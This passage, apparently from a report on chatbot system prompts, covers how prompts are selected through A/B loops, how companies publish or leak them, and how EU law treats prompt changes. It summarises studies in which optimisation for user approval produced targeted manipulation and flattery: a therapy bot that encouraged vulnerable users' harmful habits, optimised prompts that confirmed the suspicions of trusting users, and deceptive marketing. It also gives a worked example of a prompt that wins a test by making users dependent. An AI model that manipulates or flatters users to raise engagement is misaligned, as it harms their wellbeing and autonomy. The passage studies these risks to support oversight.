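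The team is also reducing human review of its code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude was writing about 90% of Claude Code by October. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, says the team aims to spend as little human time on review as it can without increasing reverts or incidents. That standard is reasonable for faults that people notice, but a 3% loss might never cause a revert or an incident. In July, at least, a person still had to approve every change to the system prompt.

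### When users like a harmful change

Claude Code users had little reason to defend the length limit. Shorter messages may have saved them some reading time, but the limit worsened the code they came for. Users of a companion app, by contrast, may enjoy a change that harms them. They would then have no reason to complain, and an A/B test on engagement would favour the change, as the tests of ChatGPT's flattering update did.

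Even in a coding tool, complaints can discourage behaviour that is good for users. Wu said that people really dislike it when Claude Code says it's time to go to sleep, and her team is building tests to catch such remarks. These remarks are mostly an annoyance in a coding tool, but a companion chatbot that suggests sleep at two in the morning may be giving good advice. Removing the suggestion would probably please its users and lengthen their sessions.

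Programmers can also be satisfied with bad code. Nolan reports that the security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of test tasks, against 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. The figures are too close to show a decline, but the fault is common, and users may not notice it because an insecure program can still run well. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, warned that novices in particular would miss such flaws. A company can scan code for vulnerabilities before it ships a prompt, but to test a companion chatbot for comparable hidden harm, it would have to follow users for weeks and measure something like their sleep or loneliness.

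## Experiments on outer loops that change their users

A selection loop relies on users' judgments, but a chatbot can also change its users, for example in what they ask for, how much they disclose or how often they want advice. A version that changes users in ways that raise its score can win a test without being any better at what they came for. No one seems to have published a measurement of this effect in a live prompt loop, so the evidence comes from mathematical models and experiments with simulated users.

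### A short-sighted learner in an outer loop

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) begins with a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable, for instance by driving away people with unusual tastes. The paper calls a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs "auto-induced distributional shift". Such a change can be welcome, as when a good collision alarm alters its own data by preventing crashes.

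The paper calls an incentive to cause such a shift "hidden" if the learner behaves as if the incentive didn't exist. A learner that maximises only its immediate score has no reason to make its users more predictable, because the benefit comes later. The paper's central idea is that adding an outer loop can reveal the incentive, even if nobody changes the score.

To test this, the researchers used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move:

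| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now but reduces the next step's reward by a full point. Constant defection therefore averages −0.5, and constant cooperation averages 0. Cooperation is the unwanted behaviour in this test because a learner that cooperates gives up immediate reward to improve its own future situation. The researchers set the learner to maximise immediate reward, and on its own it learned to defect, as they intended.

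They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and slightly varies training settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often ended up cooperating, even though each still trained for immediate reward. Learners that happened to cooperate ended up in a better position, so they scored higher at the next round of copying and spread through the population.

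Cooperation appeared even when the copying came after every step, which left no time for a delayed benefit. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now was probably also cooperating one step ago, so its current reward tends to be higher. Selection based only on current reward can therefore favour a long-term strategy.

### The news recommender

Another experiment simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each visit, the recommender chose a top article. The user's interest in that topic then rose, and users of that type became more or less likely to visit again, depending on how much the article interested them. Twenty recommenders each had their own copy of the user population. The outer loop only copied the most accurate recommenders over the least accurate every ten steps, so it closely resembles a rule that keeps the winning prompt.

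The recommenders became accurate sooner with the outer loop. Their users' interests also drifted sooner and further, and the mix of users changed faster. A more accurate recommender might cause more drift as a by-product, so the researchers compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Recommenders in the outer loop had changed their users more than those without it when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below 60%.

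The simulation assumes that recommendations change users, so it can't show that they do. The pattern held only when the user types started out roughly equal in number and the mix of users changed faster than their interests. The experiment does show that copying the winners can speed up a change in users that nobody asked for.

### Context swapping

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to the next copy of the environment after every step. A learner that cooperates improves the position of whichever learner arrives after it, so it gains no advantage over its rivals. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to an earlier copy before the next round.

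This reduced unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, both in the prisoner's dilemma and in a prediction task where a deliberately bad guess made later targets easier to predict. But with only ten learners and copying at every step, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma still reached 20% in some runs.

In the news simulation, context swapping made no significant difference to how fast or how far users changed. When the researchers used it without the outer loop, it mainly made the recommenders learn worse. They think it doesn't suit this setting because the user populations diverge, so the correct predictions change when a recommender moves to a new population.

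### Users whose preferences change

The news recommender's score was its accuracy, and a change in users doesn't alter what counts as accurate. When the score is user satisfaction, the people whose preferences have changed are also the ones giving the score. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this formally. Let $\theta_t$ be a person's state of mind at step $t$, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let $R_{\theta_t}$ be the reward that the person gives in that state. A system that adds up reactions as they arrive maximises

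$$R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}),$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the system's action and $H$, the horizon, is the number of steps it takes into account. Its actions can also change $\theta$. It can therefore raise the total by pleasing the person, or by turning the person into someone easier to please.

To define influence, the paper compares a system's policy $\pi$ with a policy of doing nothing. The system influences the person if

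$$P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}),$$

meaning that the person's states of mind would probably have developed differently without it. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for that objective influences the person. By this definition a good teacher influences people too, so influence isn't necessarily bad.

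In the paper's example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one, but this also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who awards 100 points every time he sees another. Showing him $n$ in a row earns $100(n-2)$ points in total, so the system loses points at one, breaks even at two and gains points from three onwards, even though every one goes against Bob's original preferences.

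A shorter horizon would protect Bob, but it can encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the next step will use it, while one with a longer horizon may not. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either permitted influence that people might object to or was so restrictive that doing nothing was often the only acceptable policy.

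Doing nothing is also hard to define for a chatbot that people already use. For a prompt loop, the obvious substitute is keeping the current prompt, but that prompt influences users too.

### A prompt that wins by changing its users

Suppose a chatbot helps people with everyday decisions. Users who prefer to decide for themselves come back the next day 30% of the time, and those who prefer to check each decision with the chatbot come back 60% of the time. At the start, all users prefer to decide for themselves. Then someone, meaning only to be helpful, adds the line "End by inviting the user to bring you their next decision" to the system prompt.

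The invitation annoys most people slightly, and their return rate falls to 28%. But one user in ten gets into the habit of checking. Next-day retention for the new prompt is

$$0.9 \times 28\% + 0.1 \times 60\% = 31.2\%,$$

which beats the incumbent's 30%. With 10,000 users per version, the new prompt would come out ahead about 97% of the time.

The whole gain comes from the users whose preferences changed, since everyone else liked the new prompt less. The company's rule only compares two retention figures, and nobody asked for a prompt that makes users dependent. Changing one user in ten is a lot for a single day, but the new prompt has the higher true retention as long as it changes more than one in sixteen.

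### Tests with language models

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues retrained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, some users wanted a therapy chatbot to approve of their harmful habits and rated it well when it did. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from background details and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The retrained model often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The researchers built the vulnerable users into the simulation, so the result doesn't show how common such people are among real users.

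An optimiser can produce the same kind of targeting by changing only the prompt. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, used GEPA, a program in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a system prompt to raise its score. Simulated users asked about false or speculative ideas, and the score rewarded agreement with trusting users. The resulting prompt told the model to check each user's history, then debunk the suspicions of people who had consulted professionals and confirm those of people who had acted on advice without checking it.

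This strategy was written in plain English, so people could read it, unlike a strategy stored in weights. Deleting the relevant instructions reduced the behaviour, but Biddulph and Carroll also found exceptions. In a few cases the remaining wording still produced some of the behaviour indirectly, and an optimiser doesn't need to write down a bad habit that the model already has. They also designed the score to reward flattery, which made the instructions blatant. A reviewer would find it much harder to object to a subtler instruction, such as one telling the chatbot to warmly invite users to bring it their next decision.

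Selection for approval can also encourage deception when the audience stays the same. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win over simulated audiences. In a social media setting, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. In a sales setting, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. Explicit instructions to stay truthful didn't prevent this.

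The closest evidence to Ash comes from Slingshot itself. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) generated several replies at each turn of a simulated conversation and kept the one with the best predicted effect on the user. Choosing replies only by whether the user was likely to agree achieved 95% of the predicted retention gain from a mixture of 26 signals. It also made the simulated users write shorter messages with fewer signs of distress. The researchers interpret this as people disclosing less rather than feeling better, though a company that monitored only expressed distress would have counted it as an improvement.

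These results depend on the simulator, which may not behave like real people when the chatbot does something unfamiliar. For example, simulated users agreed less with most of the retrained versions, but real users agreed more with a version retrained on the mixture when Slingshot tested it with about 6,700 people per group. Next-day retention in that test rose by 2.15 percentage points.

A test can also mislead when users change only their requests. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example of two chatbots that each write a usable routine email 90% of the time. One usually writes excellent emails, so its users go on to harder requests, where it succeeds 70% of the time. The other usually writes bland ones, so most of its users ask for another routine email. It would succeed at only 30% of the harder requests, but it gets few of them. Over two rounds, the bland chatbot scores about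 87% and the better one 81%.

One risk of prompt loops is that a prompt can raise its ratings by discouraging difficult questions. Li recommends reporting what users in each group asked as well as the overall score. The example is hypothetical, but a company with chat logs could easily compare the groups' questions.

### Assigning users afresh in each cycle

Re-randomising Ash's users between test cycles resembles context swapping, although each user keeps the same prompt until a cycle ends. If a prompt makes people dependent in one cycle, the next cycle spreads those people across all the prompts, so rival prompts benefit too.

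In the case of the decision-making chatbot, suppose the same users stayed with the same version for five cycles, and in each cycle the new prompt gave the habit to another tenth of those who still decided for themselves. By the fifth cycle, 41% of its users would have the habit, and its retention would be about 41%, an 11-point lead. With re-randomisation, its lead would never exceed 1.2 points. A prompt that takes weeks to influence users would therefore gain nothing in a two-day test.

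Re-randomisation doesn't remove the reward for influence that takes effect by the next day. Context swapping moves a learner to another context before it can benefit from its own action, whereas each of Ash's prompts keeps its users and is scored on whether they return. Slingshot could score a prompt on people who had used a different one the day before, but next-day retention would then no longer measure the effect of the conversation. Conversations bring people back both by helping them and by making them dependent, so a test can't remove the credit for dependence without also removing the credit for help.

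Re-randomisation can also hide a change that builds up over time. If the winning prompt went to everyone, after five cycles every test group would contain about the same share of people with the habit, so comparing the groups would not reveal the change. Only a permanent control group, which Slingshot doesn't keep, would show it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models a similar process, in which a platform retrains on the outputs its users choose while those outputs gradually shift the users' preferences. The build-up may be small for Ash because about half of its users drop out early.

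### How much selection eight cycles supply

In the prisoner's dilemma, larger populations and more frequent copying made the unwanted behaviour more common. It therefore matters how strongly a prompt loop selects. One measure is the bit, the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely options. Choosing among $n$ options supplies at most $\log_2 n$ bits. If cycle $k$ compares $q_k$ candidates with the incumbent, eight cycles supply at most

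$$\sum_{k=1}^{8} \log_2(q_k + 1).$$

Slingshot tested 19 candidates in total, with one to three in each cycle. The sum is largest when the candidates are spread as evenly as possible, with three in three of the cycles and two in the other five:

$$3\log_2 4 + 5\log_2 3 \approx 13.9 \text{ bits}.$$

This is equivalent to choosing one prompt from about 15,600, which is little selection compared with choosing among individual replies. Chai's best-of-four method could supply two bits of selection per reply, so seven replies could match Ash's eight cycles.

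Slingshot's simulations suggest that a logarithmic scale is sensible for the number of candidate replies. When Zhu, Cahn and colleagues increased that number from 2 to 64, each doubling added about the same amount to the selected reply's advantage on the score used to choose it. The predicted retention gain rose from 1.00 to 3.74 percentage points.

Noise reduces the useful part of those 13.9 bits, because some of each choice reflects luck. Suppose the odds that a new prompt is better are even before a test, and the test raises the probability to $p$. The test has then supplied

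$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits about which prompt is better. Cycle 8, with a probability of 98%, supplied about 0.86 bits, while cycle 4, with 63%, supplied only 0.05. All seven promotions add up to about 3.4 bits. That total leaves out what the tests revealed about losing candidates, but it is also generous, because the winner's curse inflates the probabilities.

A choice that supplies only a few bits can still change behaviour a lot. If someone had already written prompts for a patient tutor and a jealous girlfriend, one bit would be enough to select between them. In Cycle 4, the choice among four options supplied at most two bits, but one option, the brevity prompt, produced about five times as many sycophantic messages as the incumbent.

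Most of the direction therefore comes from whoever writes the candidates. For Ash, the writers are AI agents that read conversations. Users' reactions therefore influence the prompt through that reading as well as through the final test, and thousands of conversations contain far more than 14 bits. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about prompt optimisation in general, that language is often a richer medium for learning than occasional numerical scores. A language model also draws on its training, which presumably taught it a good deal about how to keep people talking.

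Ash's loop is therefore unlikely to find a manipulative strategy by selecting among random edits. More plausibly, an agent would notice that people who seek approval come back more often, then write an instruction that encourages users to seek it. Clinicians might catch such an instruction, because they read every candidate. In the benchmark version of SAGE, Zhu and colleagues also have the agents write a short report on the problem each candidate is meant to fix and the effect they expect. These reports would help reviewers question an agent's reasoning, but wouldn't warn them of side effects the agent hadn't foreseen, such as those the brevity prompt may have had.

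## What outsiders can see of a prompt change

Slingshot's clinicians read each new prompt for Ash before any user receives it. Outsiders rarely see a prompt before its release, and for most chatbots they learn of a change only if someone extracts the new text or notices different answers.

### Who publishes

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, checked whether eight AI companies published their system prompts. Anthropic and xAI did, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not. Meta and DeepSeek had released model weights, so anyone could run those models with their own prompt. But neither company disclosed the prompt behind its own chat service, according to the institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025).

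By 2026 Anthropic was nearly alone in publishing the prompts for its chat products. In April, Willison called it the only major AI lab that did so, presumably because xAI's published prompts were out of date. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to June 3, lists published prompts as a strength for Anthropic and for no other company. In late October, OpenAI's release notes still gave dates for changes to ChatGPT's features and usage allowances but didn't include the prompt. However, OpenAI does publish its instructions for Codex, which Anthropic doesn't do for Claude Code.

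### Anthropic's archive

Anthropic's archive goes back to July 2024 and now has a page for each model. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of one of these pages, has the English text of three successive prompts, dated July 24, October 30 and November 9, 2026, so anyone can compare them. In October, Anthropic added instructions for Claude to rely on the product's label for doses of children's medicine, not to give a number from memory, and to avoid asking "safety assessment questions" if it suspects someone is in a mental health crisis. In November, it added a paragraph on helping people decide how to vote, which allows Claude to name a candidate who fits the user's views, but not a party.

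Anthropic gives no reasons or test results on the page. This matters most for the crisis rule, because a counsellor might ask such questions to find out how much danger a person is in. Anthropic may have found that Claude asked them badly, or that people stopped talking when it asked. The first would be a safety reason and the second could be an engagement reason, but readers can't tell from the text whether either applies.

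The dates are ambiguous too. The voting paragraph is dated six days after the US midterm elections. Anthropic may have been preparing for later elections, or the date may mark something other than when users first received the text.

Outsiders can sometimes guess the reason for a prompt change from its timing. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the prompts of two models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The newer prompt had a long section forbidding Claude to reproduce lyrics. News that two music publishers were suing Anthropic over lyrics had broken days earlier, and he doubted that the timing was a coincidence. According to an AI-written summary that he published, Anthropic had also dropped rules against thanking users for reaching out and against inviting them to keep talking, a change that bears on engagement.

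A rule can disappear from the published text and still reach the model, so that deletion may be less worrying than it looks. Fable 5's prompt allowed Claude to end a conversation with an abusive user after one warning. This rule isn't in Fable 5.1's published prompt, but when Willison asked the model about it, the answer described detailed rules and attributed them to a separate block that Anthropic doesn't publish. The answer is weak evidence on its own, but Willison had found in April that the archive leaves out the descriptions of Claude's tools, so unpublished blocks certainly exist. Anthropic may have moved the rules about inviting conversation to an unpublished block, or trained the model until it no longer needed them.

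### xAI's repository

xAI once had a strong position on openness. Its engineer Igor Babuschkin wrote, in a post that he later deleted, that the company deliberately left its prompts unprotected because "users should be able to see" what it was asking Grok to do. By November 2025 xAI's repository on GitHub held prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X and a feature that explains posts, as well as text that xAI adds when programmers call Grok through the API.

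In its apology for the July 2025 incident, xAI blamed a line that had never appeared in its prompt repository. Willison advised xAI to update the repository automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt. That would have prevented delays and omissions by staff, but it probably would not have revealed this line, because other code had added it. xAI would have had to publish the final text that the model received.

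The repository no longer appears to match what xAI deploys. A list of xAI's repositories from September 2026 gives November 18, 2025 as the date of the last update to the prompts, although the company had updated other repositories that September. In the meantime, xAI had released several new models, and by August it was offering Grok 4.6. It is very unlikely that xAI left every prompt unchanged for almost ten months, because the instructions that outsiders extracted from Grok 4.2 included new personality variations.

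### The undocumented change of autumn 2025

xAI was still updating the repository when Grok's behaviour changed abruptly in early November 2025. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, were asking chatbots to rate the scientific reliability of a short text from 0 to 100. The text started from accepted ideas about evolution and moved to an unsupported claim that migration harms populations by eroding their genetic continuity. The researchers put the question to each model through its website and through its API. They also used two control statements, one a standard account of natural selection and the other a long-rejected theory of inheritance. Every model rated the first control at 95 or above and the second at 5 or below, so none of them was simply bad at the task.

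| Grok 4 | October 27 to November 3 | November 8 to 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score on the website | 33.2 | 71.0 |
| Standard deviation on the website | 30.6 | 2.0 |
| Mean score through the API | 24.8 | 24.8 |

In the first period, the website's scores ranged from 10 to 92. Even if the researchers had run the question only ten times, the standard error of that mean would be about 10 points, so a rise of 38 is very unlikely to be chance. The fall in scatter is even more striking, because the score a user got in October was close to random, but a week later the website reliably told users that the text was fairly sound science.

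The steady API score suggests that xAI had not changed the model behind the API, and that the cause was somewhere in the website. The only hint of the cause came from Musk, who on November 7 reposted a message citing sources inside xAI about an update to Grok's system prompts. The timing fits, but the message was second-hand and included no text that anyone could test. Scarso and colleagues found no official documentation and say they don't know what happened.

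Their own data suggest another explanation. Later that month they tested Grok 4 Fast, a quicker model, through the API, and it scored the text exactly 70 every time. If the website sent questions to several models in October and then switched to sending them all to a Fast model, the scores would first scatter and then settle at about 70, even if nobody edited the prompt. Changes to safety filters or search could also have affected the scores.

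If the prompt had been published, researchers could have tested whether it changed the score by calling Grok 4 through the API with the old prompt and then the new one, as the New York Times did with the prompts of May and July. A jump from about 33 to 71 would have made the prompt the likely cause, while if the score hadn't changed, they could have looked for another cause.

By February 2026 the website had changed again. In late November, Grok 4.1 Fast on the website had given the text an average score of 71.7. In February, under the same model name, the website gave 0 in thirteen of fifteen runs, while the API still gave 75. Lower scores are better, but Scarso and colleagues interpret the bare zeros as a malfunction rather than a judgement of the text, because Grok's slower reasoning versions gave moderate scores. The study covers one text and four short periods, so it can't show how often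 such shifts happen. Other companies' products also gave different scores on the website and through the API, but the gaps were smaller. GPT-4.1, for example, averaged 12.6 on the website and 34.7 through the API.

An API can also include hidden text. In August 2025 Willison found that GPT-5 knew the current date through OpenAI's API even when he had not supplied it, which suggests that OpenAI adds instructions there too. A steady API score therefore shows that the whole system behind the API, including any hidden instructions, held steady. A researcher who compares the API with the website is comparing two such systems.

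### What leaked prompts can add

When companies don't publish their prompts, outsiders rely on extracted text. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) merged four community collections into a set of 407 prompts from 62 companies and other developers. Only 31 were official, all from Anthropic. The researchers could not verify the rest, and 341 of the 407 had no near-duplicate in another collection to help confirm them.

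Anthropic's 31 prompt texts run from July 2024 to May 2026, an average of one every three weeks across all its models. Many came with a new model, so this average doesn't show how often Anthropic edits an existing model's prompt. Between consecutive Sonnet releases, Anthropic added or removed an average of 1,319 words, and the prompt grew by an average of 362. Between Opus releases, it added or removed an average of 1,424 words, and the prompt grew by an average of 585. The size of an edit doesn't reliably predict its effect, as Claude Code's length limit showed.

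In one leaked series of Claude prompts, each version differed from the last by about 15,000 words, more than ten times the official figure. Patsakis and colleagues treat this as instability in the leaks, not in the product. One person may extract a prompt with web search and file creation switched on, while the next may have them switched off or get only part of the text. Someone who compared the two copies could easily report an edit that never happened.

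Leaked prompts show how much the official archive omits. The researchers matched five published Claude prompts with leaked copies for the same models. The published texts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. Instructions about tools made up 17% of the published words and 57% of the leaked ones, while text about safety made up 35% and 9%. The classifier behind these percentages labeled only 35 of 48 test passages correctly, but the difference in length doesn't depend on it. Anthropic could therefore rewrite thousands of words of Claude's instructions without the change appearing in its archive.

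The comparison also gives some reason to trust what Anthropic does publish. In four of the five pairs, between 76% and 94% of the official text's five-word sequences appeared in the leaked copy, so Anthropic was apparently using the text it had published. For the fifth, Sonnet 4.6, the figure was only 38%, and the researchers don't explain why.

In the study, 286 of the 407 prompts, about 70%, contained language calling for both brevity and thoroughness. These instructions need not conflict, since they may apply to different tasks. The study examined only the prompts' text, so it can't show which combinations change a model's behaviour.

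### What users want to know

Neumann and colleagues explained to 109 people what system prompts do, using real examples from Anthropic and xAI, then surveyed them about the prompts' benefits, risks, disclosure and control. About 89% of respondents wanted at least some disclosure, but they disagreed about its form, with 27% preferring the full prompt and 23% a summary. On timing, 60% wanted the information at first use, and 55% wanted it when the system changes.

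Most participants favoured disclosure, even though 73% considered security risks a valid concern and 57% said the same of misuse. While 79% wanted some influence over prompts, only 8% wanted to edit them without restriction.

The sample is small, but even allowing for chance, more than 80% of people like the respondents want some disclosure. The respondents weren't typical users, though. They rated their own knowledge of AI at 62 out of 100 on average, and 44% used it at least daily. It also takes little effort to agree in a survey that disclosure is a good idea, and few of them would probably read 3,000 words of instructions. The answer about timing is the most useful, because ordinary users get no notice of a prompt change from either Anthropic's archive or xAI's repository.

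Most users can benefit from published prompts without reading them. Willison's program checks Anthropic's archive once a day and posts a summary of each change. He uses an OpenAI model to write the summaries because Claude's system prompt might affect how it describes the changes.

### Publication and secrecy

The argument for publishing system prompts is that outsiders can check a company's account of itself and repeat its tests. After xAI first published its prompts in May 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* welcomed the move as "genuinely interesting" in an otherwise embarrassing episode. Two months later, readers of the repository could see which line xAI deleted and when it came back. Because the history was public, they could also establish that the blamed line was missing from it.

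Companies have two main reasons for keeping system prompts secret. Someone who can read a safety rule may find a way around it, and a rival can copy a prompt that took months to refine. The first reason has some force, because a list of phrases that trigger a refusal would be much less useful once people knew which phrases to avoid. But many rules can still work after they are published. Anthropic's rule on lyrics allows songs first published before 1929 and requires Claude to rely on its own knowledge of the date rather than the user's claim, so a user who reads the rule has little reason to lie.

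Developers clearly do copy prompts. Half of the five-word sequences in a prompt for Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy also appear in the prompt for Cline, another coding agent. But most of the engineering in a prompt is probably in its tool instructions, which Anthropic withholds. A rival also can't copy the model the prompt was written for.

Keeping a prompt secret doesn't protect much. Patsakis and colleagues note that many prompts tell the model not to reveal them, and that a collection made up mostly of leaked prompts is evidence against relying on that instruction. In April 2025 someone extracted ChatGPT's emergency prompt within hours. Determined attackers and competitors can therefore usually get the text, while researchers are left with copies they can't date or verify.

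Experiments are a better reason to delay publication briefly, because users might react differently if they could look up which version they had and what it was meant to do. A company could wait until the test ends, which for Ash would take about two days. It could also withhold the few lines that would help an attacker and mark where it had cut them. With those two exceptions, the case for publishing the prompts of widely used chatbots seems clearly stronger than the case against.

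### What a useful record would hold

Outsiders couldn't answer most of the questions these cases have raised from the text of a prompt alone. Each item in the table would have helped them answer at least one.

| Item in the record | A question it could answer |
|---|---|
| The full text as the model received it, including tools and added blocks | Did Anthropic drop its rules about inviting conversation, or move them? |
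| The time of deployment and of withdrawal | Did Grok's prompt change just before its scores jumped in November 2025? |
| The product, the model and the share of users affected | Did the website start using a different model that week? |
| Test results, including those of rejected candidates | Did ChatGPT's emergency prompt reduce flattery, and by how much? |
| The reason for the change | Why should Claude avoid safety assessment questions in a crisis? |

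A record of prompt changes should give the hour of each change. xAI's hidden instructions were live for only 16 hours, so a record with one entry a day could have missed them. The record should also include rejected candidate prompts, because readers need them to correct for the winner's curse.

No public record comes close to containing all five items. Anthropic's has the core text and a date. The study of Ash has test results and a short description of each winning prompt, but only excerpts of the text. Test results are probably the hardest item to get. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that, of 30 AI agents researchers examined, 25 had developers who disclosed no internal safety results.

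Most of this would take a company little effort, since the software that deploys a prompt can also log the text, the time and the share of users who receive it. Reasons and results take more work, and a company can provide them only if someone wrote them down when the decision was made.

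## Which laws reach a change of prompt

Few companies publish a full record of their prompt changes, and as of December 2026, none of the main EU and US laws on chatbots requires them to assess, report or disclose every edit. Some of these laws apply when an edit changes what a product is for or makes it much riskier. Others prohibit certain results, whether they come from retraining the model or from one sentence in a prompt.

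### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's concept of "substantial modification" seems well suited to prompt changes, but it applies only to high-risk systems. These are mainly safety-related AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for listed purposes in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment, which Article 3 defines as demonstrating whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

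A later change is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the initial assessment, and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The provider must then assess the system again as if it were new. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives changes of operating system and software architecture as examples.

A prompt edit can qualify too. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, lists "revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities" among the changes that may alter a system's risks. An edit could also alter the risks without unlocking new capabilities. In one of the paper's examples, a retailer uses a vendor's settings page to adjust how a program scores job applicants, and the risks may change even though the code and training data haven't. Similarly, a prompt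 telling a screening chatbot to prefer applicants with unbroken careers would probably lower the ranking of parents who had taken leave.

If a system keeps learning after release, the Act does not treat changes that the provider predetermined in the first assessment as substantial modifications. The recital describes these systems as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which roughly fits Ash's automated loop. A high-risk system with a similar loop might therefore be able to keep rewriting its prompt without a new assessment, as long as the first assessment covered the loop and its limits. Providers would then have a reason to describe the permitted changes as broadly as they can.

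The Act is less clear about the A/B tests in such a loop. It exempts testing before release, but not "testing in real-world conditions". It allows such tests for high-risk systems if there is a testing plan, registration and users' informed consent. CERRE finds no equivalent provision for other systems, and leaves open whether an A/B test inside a live product counts as research on the new version or as deployment of it.

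These questions aren't urgent yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, postpones the high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028. Companion chat also isn't on the list of high-risk purposes. Emotion recognition is on the list, though, and it might cover a voice companion that infers emotions from how users sound.

### Changes measured by training compute

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Grok. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a model provider's duties only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Editing a prompt involves no training, so it falls below this threshold. The same is true when AI agents write the prompts, as they do for Ash, because the agents run models without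 training them.

The law firm CMS describes the one-third figure as a rule of thumb in *General-purpose AI models*. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A prompt edit leaves the model unchanged, so it would probably also fall outside this test. The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer. The law firm Orrick explains in *EU Commission* (2025) that the developer's later training counts as part of the same model's lifecycle.

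Training compute is a poor measure of how much a chatbot's behaviour has changed, though it may be a sensible way to decide who is responsible for a model. Naveed and Fain's personas greatly changed a model's accuracy without any training.

Two other parts of the Act apply to chatbots regardless of compute. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that uses manipulative techniques, or exploits vulnerabilities such as age or disability, in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. In a serious case, an instruction to make lonely users feel guilty about leaving could break that ban. Transparency duties, which have applied since August 2, 2026, are meant to help people recognise when they are interacting with AI (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). A company can break these rules by editing a prompt,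 though it doesn't have to check each edit against them in advance.

### Grok and the Digital Services Act

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) comes closer to requiring an assessment before a change of prompt. Under Article 34, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess their systemic risks every year, and also before deploying functionalities "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks.

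X is one of these platforms. In late 2025 and early 2026, its users asked Grok to undress real people in photos, including children. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission opened an investigation on January 26, 2026 into whether X had assessed the risks of Grok's functionalities and sent the Commission a report before deploying them. The case was still undecided in early December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports. She argues that X should have done so, because each of Grok's three variants is either part of X or a related system.

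The investigation covers Grok's image editing and X's planned switch to a Grok-based recommender, not the prompt edits of July 2025. A tool that undresses people in photos is plainly a functionality, but it is harder to call a prompt instruction one, such as the instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, even if it makes hateful posts more likely. If only new features count, X could rewrite Grok's prompt every week and assess the results once a year.

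The annual assessment is broader, since it covers the design and functioning of a service, including its algorithms. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes a recent case. In November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed how its recommender, which chooses videos according to users' earlier reactions, can lead people through one video after another about sadness, isolation or body image. TikTok can still contest the finding. A selection loop that chose a chatbot's prompt by users' reactions would raise a similar concern on a very large platform.

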